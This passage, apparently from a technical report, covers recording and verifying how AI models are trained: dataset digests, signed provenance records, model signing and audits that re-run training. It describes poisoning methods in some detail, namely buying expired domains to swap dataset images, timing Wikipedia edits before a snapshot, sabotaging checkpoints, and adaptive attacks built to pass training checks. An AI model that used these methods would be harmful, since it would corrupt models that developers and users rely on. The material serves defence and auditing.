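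A Merkle tree adds little computation. If Heron's documents average 1,000 tokens, there are about 419 million of them, and combining their digests adds a few per cent to the work of hashing. Storing the digests takes about 13 gigabytes, and a proof that one document is in the tree contains 29 digests. Agreeing on what counts as a document and keeping the tree for years are probably harder than computing it.

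### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. A digest of the list doesn't identify the images themselves, because the websites can change what they serve.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could replace images in a dataset by buying expired domains. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve new images at the old addresses. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, found the expired ones that were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset. For $1,000, the minimum shares in the paper's table range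 from 0.01% to 0.61%, with the highest in a 2014 collection of faces. The paper's text gives a slightly higher range, 0.02% to 0.79%.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, took nearly a year to collect, so by the day it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of the images for less than $1,000.

Even these small shares are enough for an attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, and trained a model on the altered copy. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60% of cases. They also bought six domains from each dataset, logged the visitors, and found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images from these domains and found no evidence that anyone had carried out a real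 attack of this kind.

The natural defence is for the publisher to record a digest of every image when first collecting it, and for users to discard any image that no longer matches. Two of the ten datasets already had such digests, but hardly anyone used them. Among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked the digests. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added digests, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

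Checking digests can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Strict checking would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, most of them probably because a website had resized or compressed them. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same after small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

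Developers who train on a dataset published as a list of image links should record the digest of the list and the digests of the images they downloaded. The image digests identify which images the model learned from, so an investigator can later compare two developers' copies, but they cannot prove that the websites served the original pictures.

A digest doesn't protect against poisoning that happens before it is computed. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a regular schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the process would reach a given article. An attacker could make a malicious edit just beforehand, and it would stay in the snapshot even if volunteers soon removed it from the website. They estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia took no other precautions. Everyone who downloaded the snapshot would get the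 same poisoned text, with a valid digest.

### What a digest of the raw files leaves out

Even if every file is exactly as the publisher intended, its digest doesn't show how the developer used it. Heron could use the same files to train one model on 90% web pages and 10% code, and another on equal amounts of each. The models would probably behave quite differently, but their lists of digests would be identical.

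| Missing fact | Why it matters | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Two teams can keep different parts of the same files | Filtering code, its settings and a digest of the result |
| Mixing proportions | A source can supply 10% or 50% of the examples | Each source's share |
| Repeats | A run can use a small file once or 40 times | Number of passes through each source |
| Order | Examples near the end can have a different effect from those near the start | Sampling code and random seed, or the full sequence |
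| Human ratings | People may produce them after training has begun | A digest of each round of ratings |
| Data added during a run | A list made at the start omits it | Its digest and the step at which it entered |
| Source of synthetic data | Text does not reliably identify the model that wrote it | The model's digest, or its name and exact version |

C2PA lists tampering with the order of training data as a way to poison a model, along with tampering with the division into training and test data. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, the developer commits to the dataset with a Merkle root, and to the random seeds, data order and learning-rate schedule in a separate part of the task description. A checker with access to the data can then rebuild the same batches.

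Synthetic data needs particular care because a new model can pick up traits from the model that generated its training text. If Heron generated the text with a model it has on file, it can record that model's digest. If it paid to use another company's model over the internet, it has no weights to hash and can only record the model's name, version and dates of use.

Developers could also record each batch used in a training run, which would capture the order of the data, repeats and late additions. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that does this. At every update, their software records a digest of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It adds these to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can later remove an entry without detection. It also repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests, to check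 that the recorded batch produces the recorded change in the weights.

Repeating a random 1% of updates is likely to detect undeclared data if the developer used it in many updates. If the developer used it in 100 updates, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 500 updates, it would be more than 99%. In Liu and Sharma's tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They have not shown that the increases stay this small for much larger models. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a disguised program that signs the entries on the developer's own machines.

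### A separate record for each transformation

Batch-by-batch records describe the data as it enters training, usually after several rounds of cleaning. Each round counts as a build, so Chaudhuri and colleagues want its result to be a separate dataset with its own linked record. These transformations include removing duplicates, filling in missing fields from another dataset, rotating images to make extra examples, and generating synthetic data.

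For `web-mix-v3`, the chain might have three steps. A crawler collects web pages, a filter keeps the English ones, and a script removes duplicates and adds computer code. The record for each step lists the program version, the settings, and the digests of the inputs and output. Heron's training record needs only the digest of `web-mix-v3`, because a reader can follow the links back from there.

Suppose Heron later discovers that the filter had been deleting every page with a table. Engineers can search for that version of the filter, then find the datasets it produced and the models that used them. They can also rerun the filter without repeating the crawl, provided Heron kept the raw pages. If Heron deleted them to save space, the digests still show how the steps connect, but nobody can inspect the raw pages.

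This approach suits datasets imported and stored as fixed versions. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that continuously growing data, such as anonymised search logs, may need more specialised treatment. The simplest solution is to freeze a copy before training and record its digest. In 2024, Google recorded where its data came from but could not yet tell from those records whether anyone had tampered with it.

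Croissant is a shared format for recording much of this. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, and the major dataset-hosting sites support the format. A publisher can give a SHA-256 digest for each file. Version 1.1, released in early 2026, added standard terms for stating what a dataset derives from, which process made it and who was responsible. Publishers can attach these statements to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. For example, the publisher of an image dataset could name the person or program that produced each label.

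Chaudhuri and colleagues were also considering using Croissant to give the same data the same digest. Digests depend on exact bytes, so saving a table as CSV instead of JSON, or recompressing a file with different settings, produces a new digest even though the data hasn't changed. Croissant describes data as records with named fields, regardless of the file format. A tool could read the records, write each one out in a fixed form and hash the result.

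The specification does not yet define that fixed form. Its digests cover files as the publisher stores them, so the makers of different tools would still have to agree on the order of the fields and how to write numbers and dates. Publishers should leave out the digest of any file that is still changing. Several of the specification's sample `sha256` values have 32 characters instead of 64, so they cannot match any file.

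### Identifying private data without publishing it

Some developers cannot publish their data, perhaps because it contains medical records or because they paid a supplier for it. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a published digest, but anyone who already has a copy of the data can compute the same digest, so competitors could confirm that Heron used a particular commercial dataset.

Short or predictable entries are easier to guess from their digests. At an assumed ten million guesses per second, a snooper could hash all ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers in about 17 minutes and compare the results with a published digest. Merkle proofs can leak information in the same way, because the photographer who checks picture C also receives the digest of its neighbour, D.

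To stop outsiders from testing guesses about the data, the developer can hash it together with a secret random number, called a nonce. Outsiders would then have to guess the nonce too. The developer publishes H(nonce, data), known as a commitment, instead of H(data). The developer can't later pretend to have committed to something else, because that would require two inputs with the same digest. To prove what the data was, the developer gives an auditor the data and the nonce. In a Merkle tree, every example needs its own nonce, because revealing a shared one would let people test guesses about the other examples.

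Commitments also prevent people from matching datasets across records. If researchers find poison in a public dataset, they can search ordinary records for its digest, but a commitment to the same dataset will not match. A reasonable compromise is to use ordinary digests for public datasets and commitments for private ones. Developers should also publish the commitment before training, ideally in a log that nobody can edit, as *Poisoned Acoustics* recommends. Otherwise they could wait for a dispute and then commit to a cleaned-up version of the dataset.

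A commitment fixes the data but doesn't prove that the model learned from it. Zero-knowledge proofs can, using cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask the developer questions, such as how many examples came from a certain website, and receive answers with proofs. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the approach to XGBoost, which builds models from decision trees, and is designed to reveal nothing beyond the commitments.

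Language models take much more computation to handle this way. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving a single step took between 17 and 31 seconds, although checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. Those steps fine-tuned only small matrices added to the model. Even at 17 seconds per step, proofs for Heron's planned 100,000 steps would take more than 19 days, and each of Heron's steps involves far more calculation.

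Liu and Sharma's system needs less computation because it repeats only a sample of the steps. If a developer releases the weights but keeps the data private, outsiders can still use the system to check that a public benchmark's questions were not in the training data.

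## Capturing and signing the record

Most training is harder to record than the Heron example, which used one script, one configuration file and one hosted platform. A large training run can last for weeks, whereas a program usually compiles in minutes or hours. In that time, machines fail, engineers restart the job from a checkpoint, and somebody may lower the learning rate by hand because the loss has started to climb.

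A record written at the start of training misses what happens later, such as restarts, and anyone who writes it at the end has to reconstruct those events from memory. When one cluster cleans the data, another trains the model and a third fine-tunes it, no single system handles the whole process.

Companies often think about provenance too late, and Google had difficulty adding it to existing training workflows. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise others to start with fixed identifiers for every dataset and model, like those in Google's catalogue.

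### Three ways to capture a run

Once the files have stable identifiers, something has to note which of them each job used. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three methods.

One way to capture the record is to add logging to the libraries that training code already uses to load data and save checkpoints. Every time a job loads a dataset, the library writes an entry with the dataset's name and version. These entries are easy to understand, but they cover only jobs that use the library, so a researcher who opens a file with ordinary Python code leaves no entry.

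Another method is to mine the low-level logs that storage systems keep of every file access. Researchers don't have to change their code, and the log records a script's file reads whichever library it uses. But the entries are hard to interpret. A log might show that an account called `trainer-12` read 4,000 files on Tuesday morning, but not which dataset they belonged to or which of the account's three running jobs read them. A job may also read files only to test a model, so a file that appears in the log wasn't necessarily used for training.

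The most thorough method is to run each job in an execution sandbox, which blocks access to everything except the inputs and outputs the job declares in advance, and records what goes in and out. Chaudhuri and colleagues regard this as the ideal, but it works only if the organisation requires everyone to use it.

| Method | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in data and checkpoint libraries | Datasets and checkpoints, by name and version | Anything the job reads or writes by another route |
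| Mining infrastructure logs | Every file access on the logged systems | Which dataset, job or model the access belonged to; data from outside those systems |
| Sandbox with declared inputs and outputs | Everything that enters or leaves the job | What the job did with its inputs; any job run outside the sandbox |

Suppose a Heron engineer adds 50 gigabytes of text at step 12,000. If the text comes from Heron's own storage, the storage log will include the access, though connecting it to the right model may take someone an afternoon. If the engineer's script streams the text straight from a website, the storage log won't include it. The data library will log the text only if the script uses that library. A sandbox would stop the script until the engineer declared the new input, which would improve the record but interrupt the engineer's work.

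In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google were considering using storage logs to complete records that the training platform had started, because they thought fully sandboxing training would be difficult and costly. Comparing the two sources would also be a useful check, because a file that appears only in the storage log is either a harmless test set or an undeclared input.

All three methods deal with files, and none of them counts training steps or measures how a job mixed its data. Those facts have to come from the configuration and the training program itself, so it matters who controls that program.

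### Who writes the record

The training script is the wrong place to write the record, even though it reads the configuration and counts the steps, because the person who starts the job can usually edit the script. A Heron engineer with a deadline could change `stepsCompleted` from 20,000 to 100,000 by editing one line. A compromised library that the script imports could make the same change without the engineer's knowledge.

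For the higher SLSA levels, the program that generates the record has to run somewhere that the person who starts a training job does not control. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that machine learning needs "custom reusable trainers". With these, the platform's operator would maintain a standard way of running training jobs, users would supply inputs, and a separate program would write and sign the record. The trainers would have to support GPUs and similar chips, which ordinary build services rarely need to do.

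A separate program can hash the input files, record the code version and time the job without any help from the user's script, but it cannot easily count training steps. To count them, the operator would also have to control the training loop (the code that feeds in batches and updates the weights), and researchers like to write their own.

### Prototypes of a trustworthy record writer

The prototype that accompanied Google's 2023 proposal relies on existing build services to handle the problem. *SLSA for Models*, which shares a Sigstore code repository with the model-signing tool, generates SLSA provenance for models trained on Google Cloud or GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Its example job trains an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. The user can choose TensorFlow or PyTorch and one of six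 file formats, and the service produces a record for the resulting file.

This showed that the SLSA format can describe a training job, but it did not test the features that make training hard to record. The prototype does not support GPUs or other accelerators, and support for jobs that take several hours was left for future work. For both reasons, it could not record Heron's run, which used 64 GPUs for 40 hours.

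The prototype also had a smaller problem with models that TensorFlow saves as a directory of files instead of a single file. The provenance generator and the model-signing tool computed different hashes for these models, so the developers postponed support until there was a standard hashing method. Without one, anyone combining the two tools could have a valid signature and a valid training record for the same model, but no automatic way to match them.

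*AIBoMGen* takes control of the training code. It is a proof-of-concept platform from Ghent University, which Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe as a neutral observer of the run. A user uploads a dataset, a model file and parameters such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The user cannot log in to the machine or upload a training script. A worker program belonging to the platform then does the following:

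1. It downloads the inputs and trains the model inside an isolated container.
2. It collects the settings, logs, performance figures and details of the software environment while the job runs.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and lists them in a signed in-toto attestation.
4. It writes and signs an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format, which refers to the attestation.

Because the platform's own code runs the training loop, the platform can attest to how many epochs the job completed. This makes it better for spotting undertrained models than a system that relies on the epoch count reported by the training script.

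Vandendriessche and colleagues timed the system on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. These are the averages.

| Epochs | Training time (seconds) | Time to generate the record (seconds) | Record time as a share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 23.9 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 114.7 | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 | 0.2% |

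Generating the record takes about 0.4 seconds however long the training lasts, because extra epochs don't add files to describe. A large model would take longer. Heron's weights occupy about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need 14 seconds for the weights alone. That is still negligible beside 40 hours of training, so time is not the main objection to this design.

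The main objection to the platform is that it runs only pre-approved TensorFlow jobs that classify items or predict numbers, using tables or images. Someone has to vet and add any other framework or script before users can run it. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this restriction because, they argue, users who could run arbitrary code on the workers could bypass or falsify the record. They present the platform as a reference design that is not ready for production.

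The locked-down version still has weaknesses. A Keras model file (Keras is TensorFlow's usual interface) can contain a custom layer with code that runs when somebody loads the model. The platform uses TensorFlow's safe loading mode and runs the job in a container, but an attacker who got around both could still corrupt the process. The prototype also signs everything with one key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge records for every user. Finally, the platform accepts a poisoned dataset if it is in the correct format, and produces an accurate record of training on it.

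In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) consider a developer who pays a cloud company to train a model. The company might shorten the training to save money, and would then have little reason to record it honestly. *Atlas*, a prototype from Intel Labs, relies on a trusted execution environment to protect the training job. This is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's software. The processor can also issue a signed statement of which software it loaded there.

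In Atlas, a monitoring program checks the computing environment before the job begins and hashes all inputs and outputs. The training code runs inside the trusted environment. When an operation finishes, the program signs a record of it with a key that the trusted environment generated. The record includes the hashes of the records for the operation's inputs, which links the model to the dataset's record and to that of any base model. A public or private log then stores the records so that nobody can replace one without being noticed.

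Spoczynski and colleagues tried this on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an older but still widely used language model. The other, run on Intel server processors, adapted a BGE reranker, which orders search results by relevance. They integrated Atlas with Kubeflow, a common tool for managing training jobs, without major changes to the jobs. Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests, and generating the records accounted for most of the extra time in the BERT case.

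An extra 8% would add just over three hours to a 40-hour run, which many companies would accept to get a record they could show to a suspicious customer. But Spoczynski and colleagues call the measurements preliminary and give only an upper limit for all the tests together. Fine-tuning a small model is also much easier to protect than training a large one from scratch. Atlas uses Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines, which protects the main processor. It secures the transfer of data to a GPU, but support for verifying GPUs and other accelerators was still weak, and Spoczynski and colleagues left coordinating trusted environments across many machines for later. In a run like Heron's, GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic, so an Atlas record would mostly provide evidence about the main processor, which does very little of it.

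Vandendriessche and colleagues object to trusted hardware more generally because it adds cost, ties the developer to certain chips, and depends on near-perfect isolation. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such environments through side channels such as timing. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude side-channel and physical attacks from the threats that Atlas addresses. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in a later version of AIBoMGen, which could put its workers inside trusted environments and let users bring more of their own code. That seems the most promising direction, because few researchers will give up their own training scripts for a better record. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has set up groups on model lifecycle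 provenance and on GPU-based model integrity.

### How model signing works

Tools for signing finished models are much further along than tools for recording how developers trained them. OpenSSF's model-signing project has a stable format, working software and some large users.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing program puts one signature on a manifest, which lists the digests of all the model's files. The check fails if somebody replaces the tokenizer, even if the weights are unchanged. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

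A developer can sign the manifest with an ordinary secret key, but then has to keep that key safe for years and tell everyone if it leaks. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offered signing with long-lived keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that people rarely used it, probably because managing the keys was tedious and signing slowed uploads.

The project therefore recommends Sigstore, a free service that replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one. Signing a model with it involves these steps:

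1. The signing program hashes the model's files and creates a temporary key pair.
2. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training job can use an identity of its own.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
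4. The program signs the manifest, and the temporary secret key is then of no further use.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

Users then check that the signature came from the identity they expected, such as Heron's release account, instead of finding and storing Heron's public key.

The log is for detecting misuse of an identity. If a rogue employee signs an unauthorised model as Heron, the signature will be valid, but Heron can find it if it checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to monitor the log for their own identities, and describes a tool for doing so as still in development. A company that doesn't want competitors to see when it signs models can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then fewer outsiders will be watching the log.

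A model signature contains file names, digests and the signer's identity, with room for more information later. The training record is a second signed statement about the same digests. Both use the in-toto format, so the signing process is much the same. Ideally, the build platform signs the record and the developer signs the release, each with its own identity.

A signature made at the end of training also relies on nobody having tampered with the run itself, as Google pointed out in April 2025.

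### When to sign checkpoints

Training jobs save checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash. An attacker who can write to the storage system can alter a checkpoint and wait for the next restart. In an interview published as OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI, says that interns have sabotaged other interns' training jobs in this way, and that the finished models had poor accuracy. Someone who sees only the finished model could easily mistake it for an undertrained one.

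Signing each checkpoint prevents this if the job also checks the signature before loading the file. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint for long jobs in shared computing environments. But their library left checkpoint signing off by default, because checkpoints can be huge and signing them causes delays.

The delay would be modest for a run like Heron's. Heron completed 20,000 steps in 40 hours, so saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would mean saving one every two hours. A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger than the published model because it also holds a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, Heron's would be about 98 gigabytes. One core hashing a gigabyte per second would take about 98 seconds, or a little over 1% of the time between checkpoints. The signing library can hash a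 large file in pieces, so 16 cores could finish in about six seconds if the storage system could supply the data fast enough.

The signature should cover every file that the job reads when it restarts. If Heron signs only the weights, a saboteur could change the saved learning rate or the file that records the job's position in the data. The job should also sign immediately after saving, before anyone else has time to alter the files. Since a Sigstore certificate lasts only long enough for one signature, the job will need a new one each time, which it can request under an automated identity without an engineer's help.

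Signing checkpoints also makes restarts easier to record. If each restart has its own record that lists the previous checkpoint as a dependency, the manifest already contains the digests for the next record.

On a private cluster where only two or three people can write to the storage, it may be enough to sign the checkpoints that leave the cluster. Signing checkpoints doesn't help if a saboteur changes the training code, because the job will then produce the damaged checkpoint itself and sign it correctly.

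### Who signs models now

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), which announced the stable April 2025 release of the signing software, recommends signing models during training and checking the signatures whenever somebody later uploads the model, deploys it in an application or builds another model from it. The release caused some trouble for early adopters who were already using one of the test formats. Partly for that reason, the project published the format as a separate specification in June 2025. The specification also allows programmers to write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

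Version 1.1 followed in October 2025 and added support for hardware security keys. The package for version 1.1.1 was still labeled "alpha". In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come out soon.

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them with its own certificate just before publication, and the website shows a "Signed" badge. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, has a badge. Users can check from the signature that they have the copy NVIDIA released, but they have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

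OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models. Authors upload a model as usual, and the site signs it in the background using the author's Kaggle identity. A year later, Maruseac described Kaggle's software as signing and checking models, but he also said that the project was still working with Kaggle on it. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore with an IBM identity. IBM's *Signature verification* page calls this an experimental feature that may change in ways that break existing tools.

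NVIDIA and Kaggle sign models when they are uploaded, so if somebody alters a model between the end of training and the upload, the site will sign the altered version. Chaudhuri and colleagues knew about this weakness but wanted sites to offer signing anyway, because many training frameworks could not yet sign models and sites would otherwise have to reject unsigned ones. Signing at upload still exposes impostors such as PoisonGPT, because the signature carries the wrong identity.

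None of these signatures includes a training record. Maruseac wants version 2 to change that by putting several signed statements about a model in one file, such as its digests, its test scores and a statement that it was quantized from another model. At present each statement needs its own file, so a model with a long history might come with a few weight files and dozens of statement files. The group's first idea was a text file with one signed statement per line, but anyone could delete an unflattering line without invalidating the remaining signatures. As of July 2026 the group had not settled on a format, and version 2 could not go ahead without one.

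Automatic checking is also missing. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX will eventually verify each model and refuse to load it if the check fails. Until then, signing mostly benefits people who run the check themselves or trust the website's badge, and the badge gives no protection if an attacker controls the website.

### Signatures that must last for years

A hospital may use a model for a decade, and an investigator may need its training record after that. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) assumes that software signatures must remain verifiable for "years or decades".

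A signature made with a short-lived certificate can still be verified after the certificate expires, as long as a trusted timestamp proves that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The greater danger is that somebody finds a way to forge the type of signature that the developer used. After that, an old signature no longer proves who made it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, so readers cannot tell from it whether model signatures are affected. The companies said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. The announcement gives developers who sign training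 records a reason to move to those standards sooner, but not to discard their existing signatures.

The model-signing tool's documentation uses elliptic-curve keys, which are not post-quantum, and hardware security keys must also be of this type. Sigstore (2025) planned to let people sign with post-quantum keys as soon as possible and to convert its own services once reliable software was available. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the company's two years of work to let Sigstore's components accept different signing algorithms. The company also wrote software for two post-quantum methods.

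Post-quantum signatures are large. OpenSSF gives 70 to 72 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature and 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, one of the new standard types. Three kilobytes is negligible next to a 14-gigabyte model, but it adds up in a public log that stores signatures for a large share of the world's software. *Simplicity through Transparency*, a conference talk from Transparency.dev, presents a redesign of Sigstore that centres on the log for this reason.

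Upgrading the log would help even before the individual signatures are upgraded. A developer posting as Hayden-IO has proposed that Sigstore sign its log with both a current method and ML-DSA-65, so that the log stays reliable even if the individual signatures in it do not. Hayden-IO points out that an attacker who recovered an old signing key would still have to enter any forged signature in the log, where the key's owner could discover it.

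Developers can also re-sign important records with a post-quantum key and keep both signatures. They need to do this while the original signature is still hard to forge, because the new signature proves only that the record existed when it was re-signed.

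## Checking a record that someone else supplies

Suppose a hospital has downloaded `heron-7b` and its training record, and wants to use the model to summarise patients' notes. A program can do the routine checks in a few minutes. The procedure here adapts SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying artifacts.

The hospital first needs a list of the build platforms it trusts. Each entry gives the platform's name, its public key and the highest SLSA level the hospital will credit it with, which may be lower than the level the platform claims. The program then makes five checks:

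1. It recomputes the model's digest and compares it with the one in the record's `subject` field. If they differ, the record describes some other file. The download may be damaged, somebody may have converted the model to another format, or an attacker may have swapped it. If a fresh download from Heron gives the same result, the hospital should treat the file as having no record.
2. It verifies the signature. A failure means that somebody changed the record after signing or used a different key. The hospital can't rely on anything in the record, including the parts that look right, although the model itself may be fine.
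3. It confirms that the signer may speak for the platform named in the `builder` field. A record signed from a Heron engineer's personal account would pass the signature check and fail here. It may be perfectly honest, but it is only one employee's word, and SLSA treats it as Build Level 1.
4. It compares the build type and the external parameters with the values the hospital expected. A mismatch means that the record is probably genuine but the model is not the one the hospital thought it was getting. For example, the code may have come from a copy of Heron's repository that somebody else controls. An unfamiliar parameter also counts as a failure.
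5. It follows the dependency list to the records of any base model and datasets, and repeats the checks on them. If the base model's record fails, the hospital still knows what Heron did, but not what Heron started with.

SLSA makes the last check optional because every chain eventually reaches something without a record, so somebody has to decide where to stop. After checking an artifact and its dependencies, a verifier can sign a summary of the result so that the work doesn't have to be repeated. A site that hosts models could also check each record at upload, which would help all its users, but the hospital should still run its own checks after downloading.

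Comparing the record with expected values is the hardest check to apply to models. For ordinary software, one option is to accept the first version of a package and raise an alert when a later version's record differs. That works if the repository and settings rarely change. A new release of a model usually has new data and new settings, so the hospital would get alerts for almost every release and soon start ignoring them.

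It would be better for Heron to publish the expected values through a channel that an attacker can't easily edit. If Heron's list includes no time limit, the 40-hour limit in the record of `heron-7b` will fail the check, and somebody at the hospital will have a reason to ask how far the run got.

### Unaltered records and true records

A false record can pass all five checks, because they show only that the record has not changed since a particular platform signed it. SLSA says that a Level 3 record is accurate if the user trusts the build platform, and it does not cover a malicious insider who runs that platform. Heron owns the platform that signs its records, so a user who relies on them has to trust Heron.

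A company might lie in a provenance record to charge a customer for more training than it carried out, hide the use of pirated books, or pass off somebody else's base model as its own work. For commercial software, SLSA suggests preferring vendors that back their claims with credible evidence, writing SLSA requirements into contracts, or asking for certification by an outside auditor. The auditor then needs a way to test the record's claims.

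Benchmark scores are a poor test of whether training followed the record, so an auditor has to examine the training itself. *OVIG* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly manipulated parts of a training run to make an image classifier give wrong answers on ten chosen pictures. All ten attacks worked, but the classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Re-running part of the training

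The most direct test is to repeat some of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed a form of this test, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints and a list of the batches used between them. The auditor picks two checkpoints, repeats the listed steps from the first and compares the result with the second. If the developer skipped steps or used different data, the result should not match the second checkpoint.

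Repeating 1,000 steps of Heron's run would take the same 64 GPUs about two hours. If Heron saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it would have to keep roughly two terabytes of checkpoints. The auditor would also need the code and the training data, which Heron may not want to share.

Repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same weights, even when the record is accurate. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different GPUs add in different orders. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to make changes small enough to be accepted too.

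Proof-of-learning reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance. Researchers have shown that a developer can produce checkpoints that pass the check without doing the declared training. The risk of this grows with the length of training between checkpoints, because differences between honest runs accumulate and the auditor has to allow for more of them. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, cites attack papers from 2022 and 2023. Papernot co-wrote both the original proof-of-learning proposal and the second attack paper, which describes the method as "currently more broken than you think".

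*OVIG* (2026) aims to leave less room for cheating when a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. The auditor compares gradients, which show how each weight should change next, rather than the weights themselves. The auditor also looks at the whole spread of differences, since an average can hide a large change to a few weights. *OVIG* bases the allowed difference on honest training runs on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

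OVIG was then tested against four ways of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision than agreed, and altering the input data. Each was tried on a language model with 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B), an older language model, an image classifier and an image generator. OVIG caught every altered stretch of training. In a harder test, the attacker knew the rules and made the largest change that would still pass. This attack changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B when there was no check, and none when OVIG was used.

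The researchers also ran the harder attack against a version of proof-of-learning. When the auditor compared weights after every step on Qwen3-4B, the attack changed no answers, but it moved the model about 90 times as far towards the attacker's targets as it did under OVIG. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that the attack succeeded against proof-of-learning with checks at every step, so the result may depend on the model.

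OVIG added 14.3% to the computation for Qwen3-4B, not counting the initial honest runs. Most of the tests trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, so the added computation and accuracy for a full training run are unknown. OVIG also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's saved state, which affects later updates.

The check can also reject honest training. With an allowance set on the early part of a run, it wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of later honest steps. When the researchers set a looser allowance on one dataset and applied it to another, the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches. At that rate, an auditor who checked 20 honest stretches would have about a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one, assuming independent errors. A single failure is therefore a reason to check again before accusing anyone of fraud.

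An auditor also catches only the cheating in the stretches they choose to repeat. Suppose a run has 50 stretches, the developer cheats in one, and the auditor checks five at random. The developer has a 90% chance of getting away with it. OVIG makes up for this with money, by having the developer put down a deposit that it loses if a check fails. Honest training pays better than cheating if

```
(p − f) × (payment + penalty) > saving + (1 − p) × other gain
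```

where p is the chance of catching the cheat and f is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. If p is 10%, f is 0.5%, and the cheat saves $5,000 with no other gain, the payment and penalty together must exceed about $53,000. This should deter a company that cuts corners to save money. Somebody who expects to gain millions from a backdoor would need a far larger deterrent.

Liu and Sharma's system repeats a sample of updates in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Developers can see the fingerprints it takes of the weights, so Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint. They could not meaningfully change the model's answers without being detected. Their system suits large runs better than storing every checkpoint, provided the developer can't imitate the disguised program that signs the entries.

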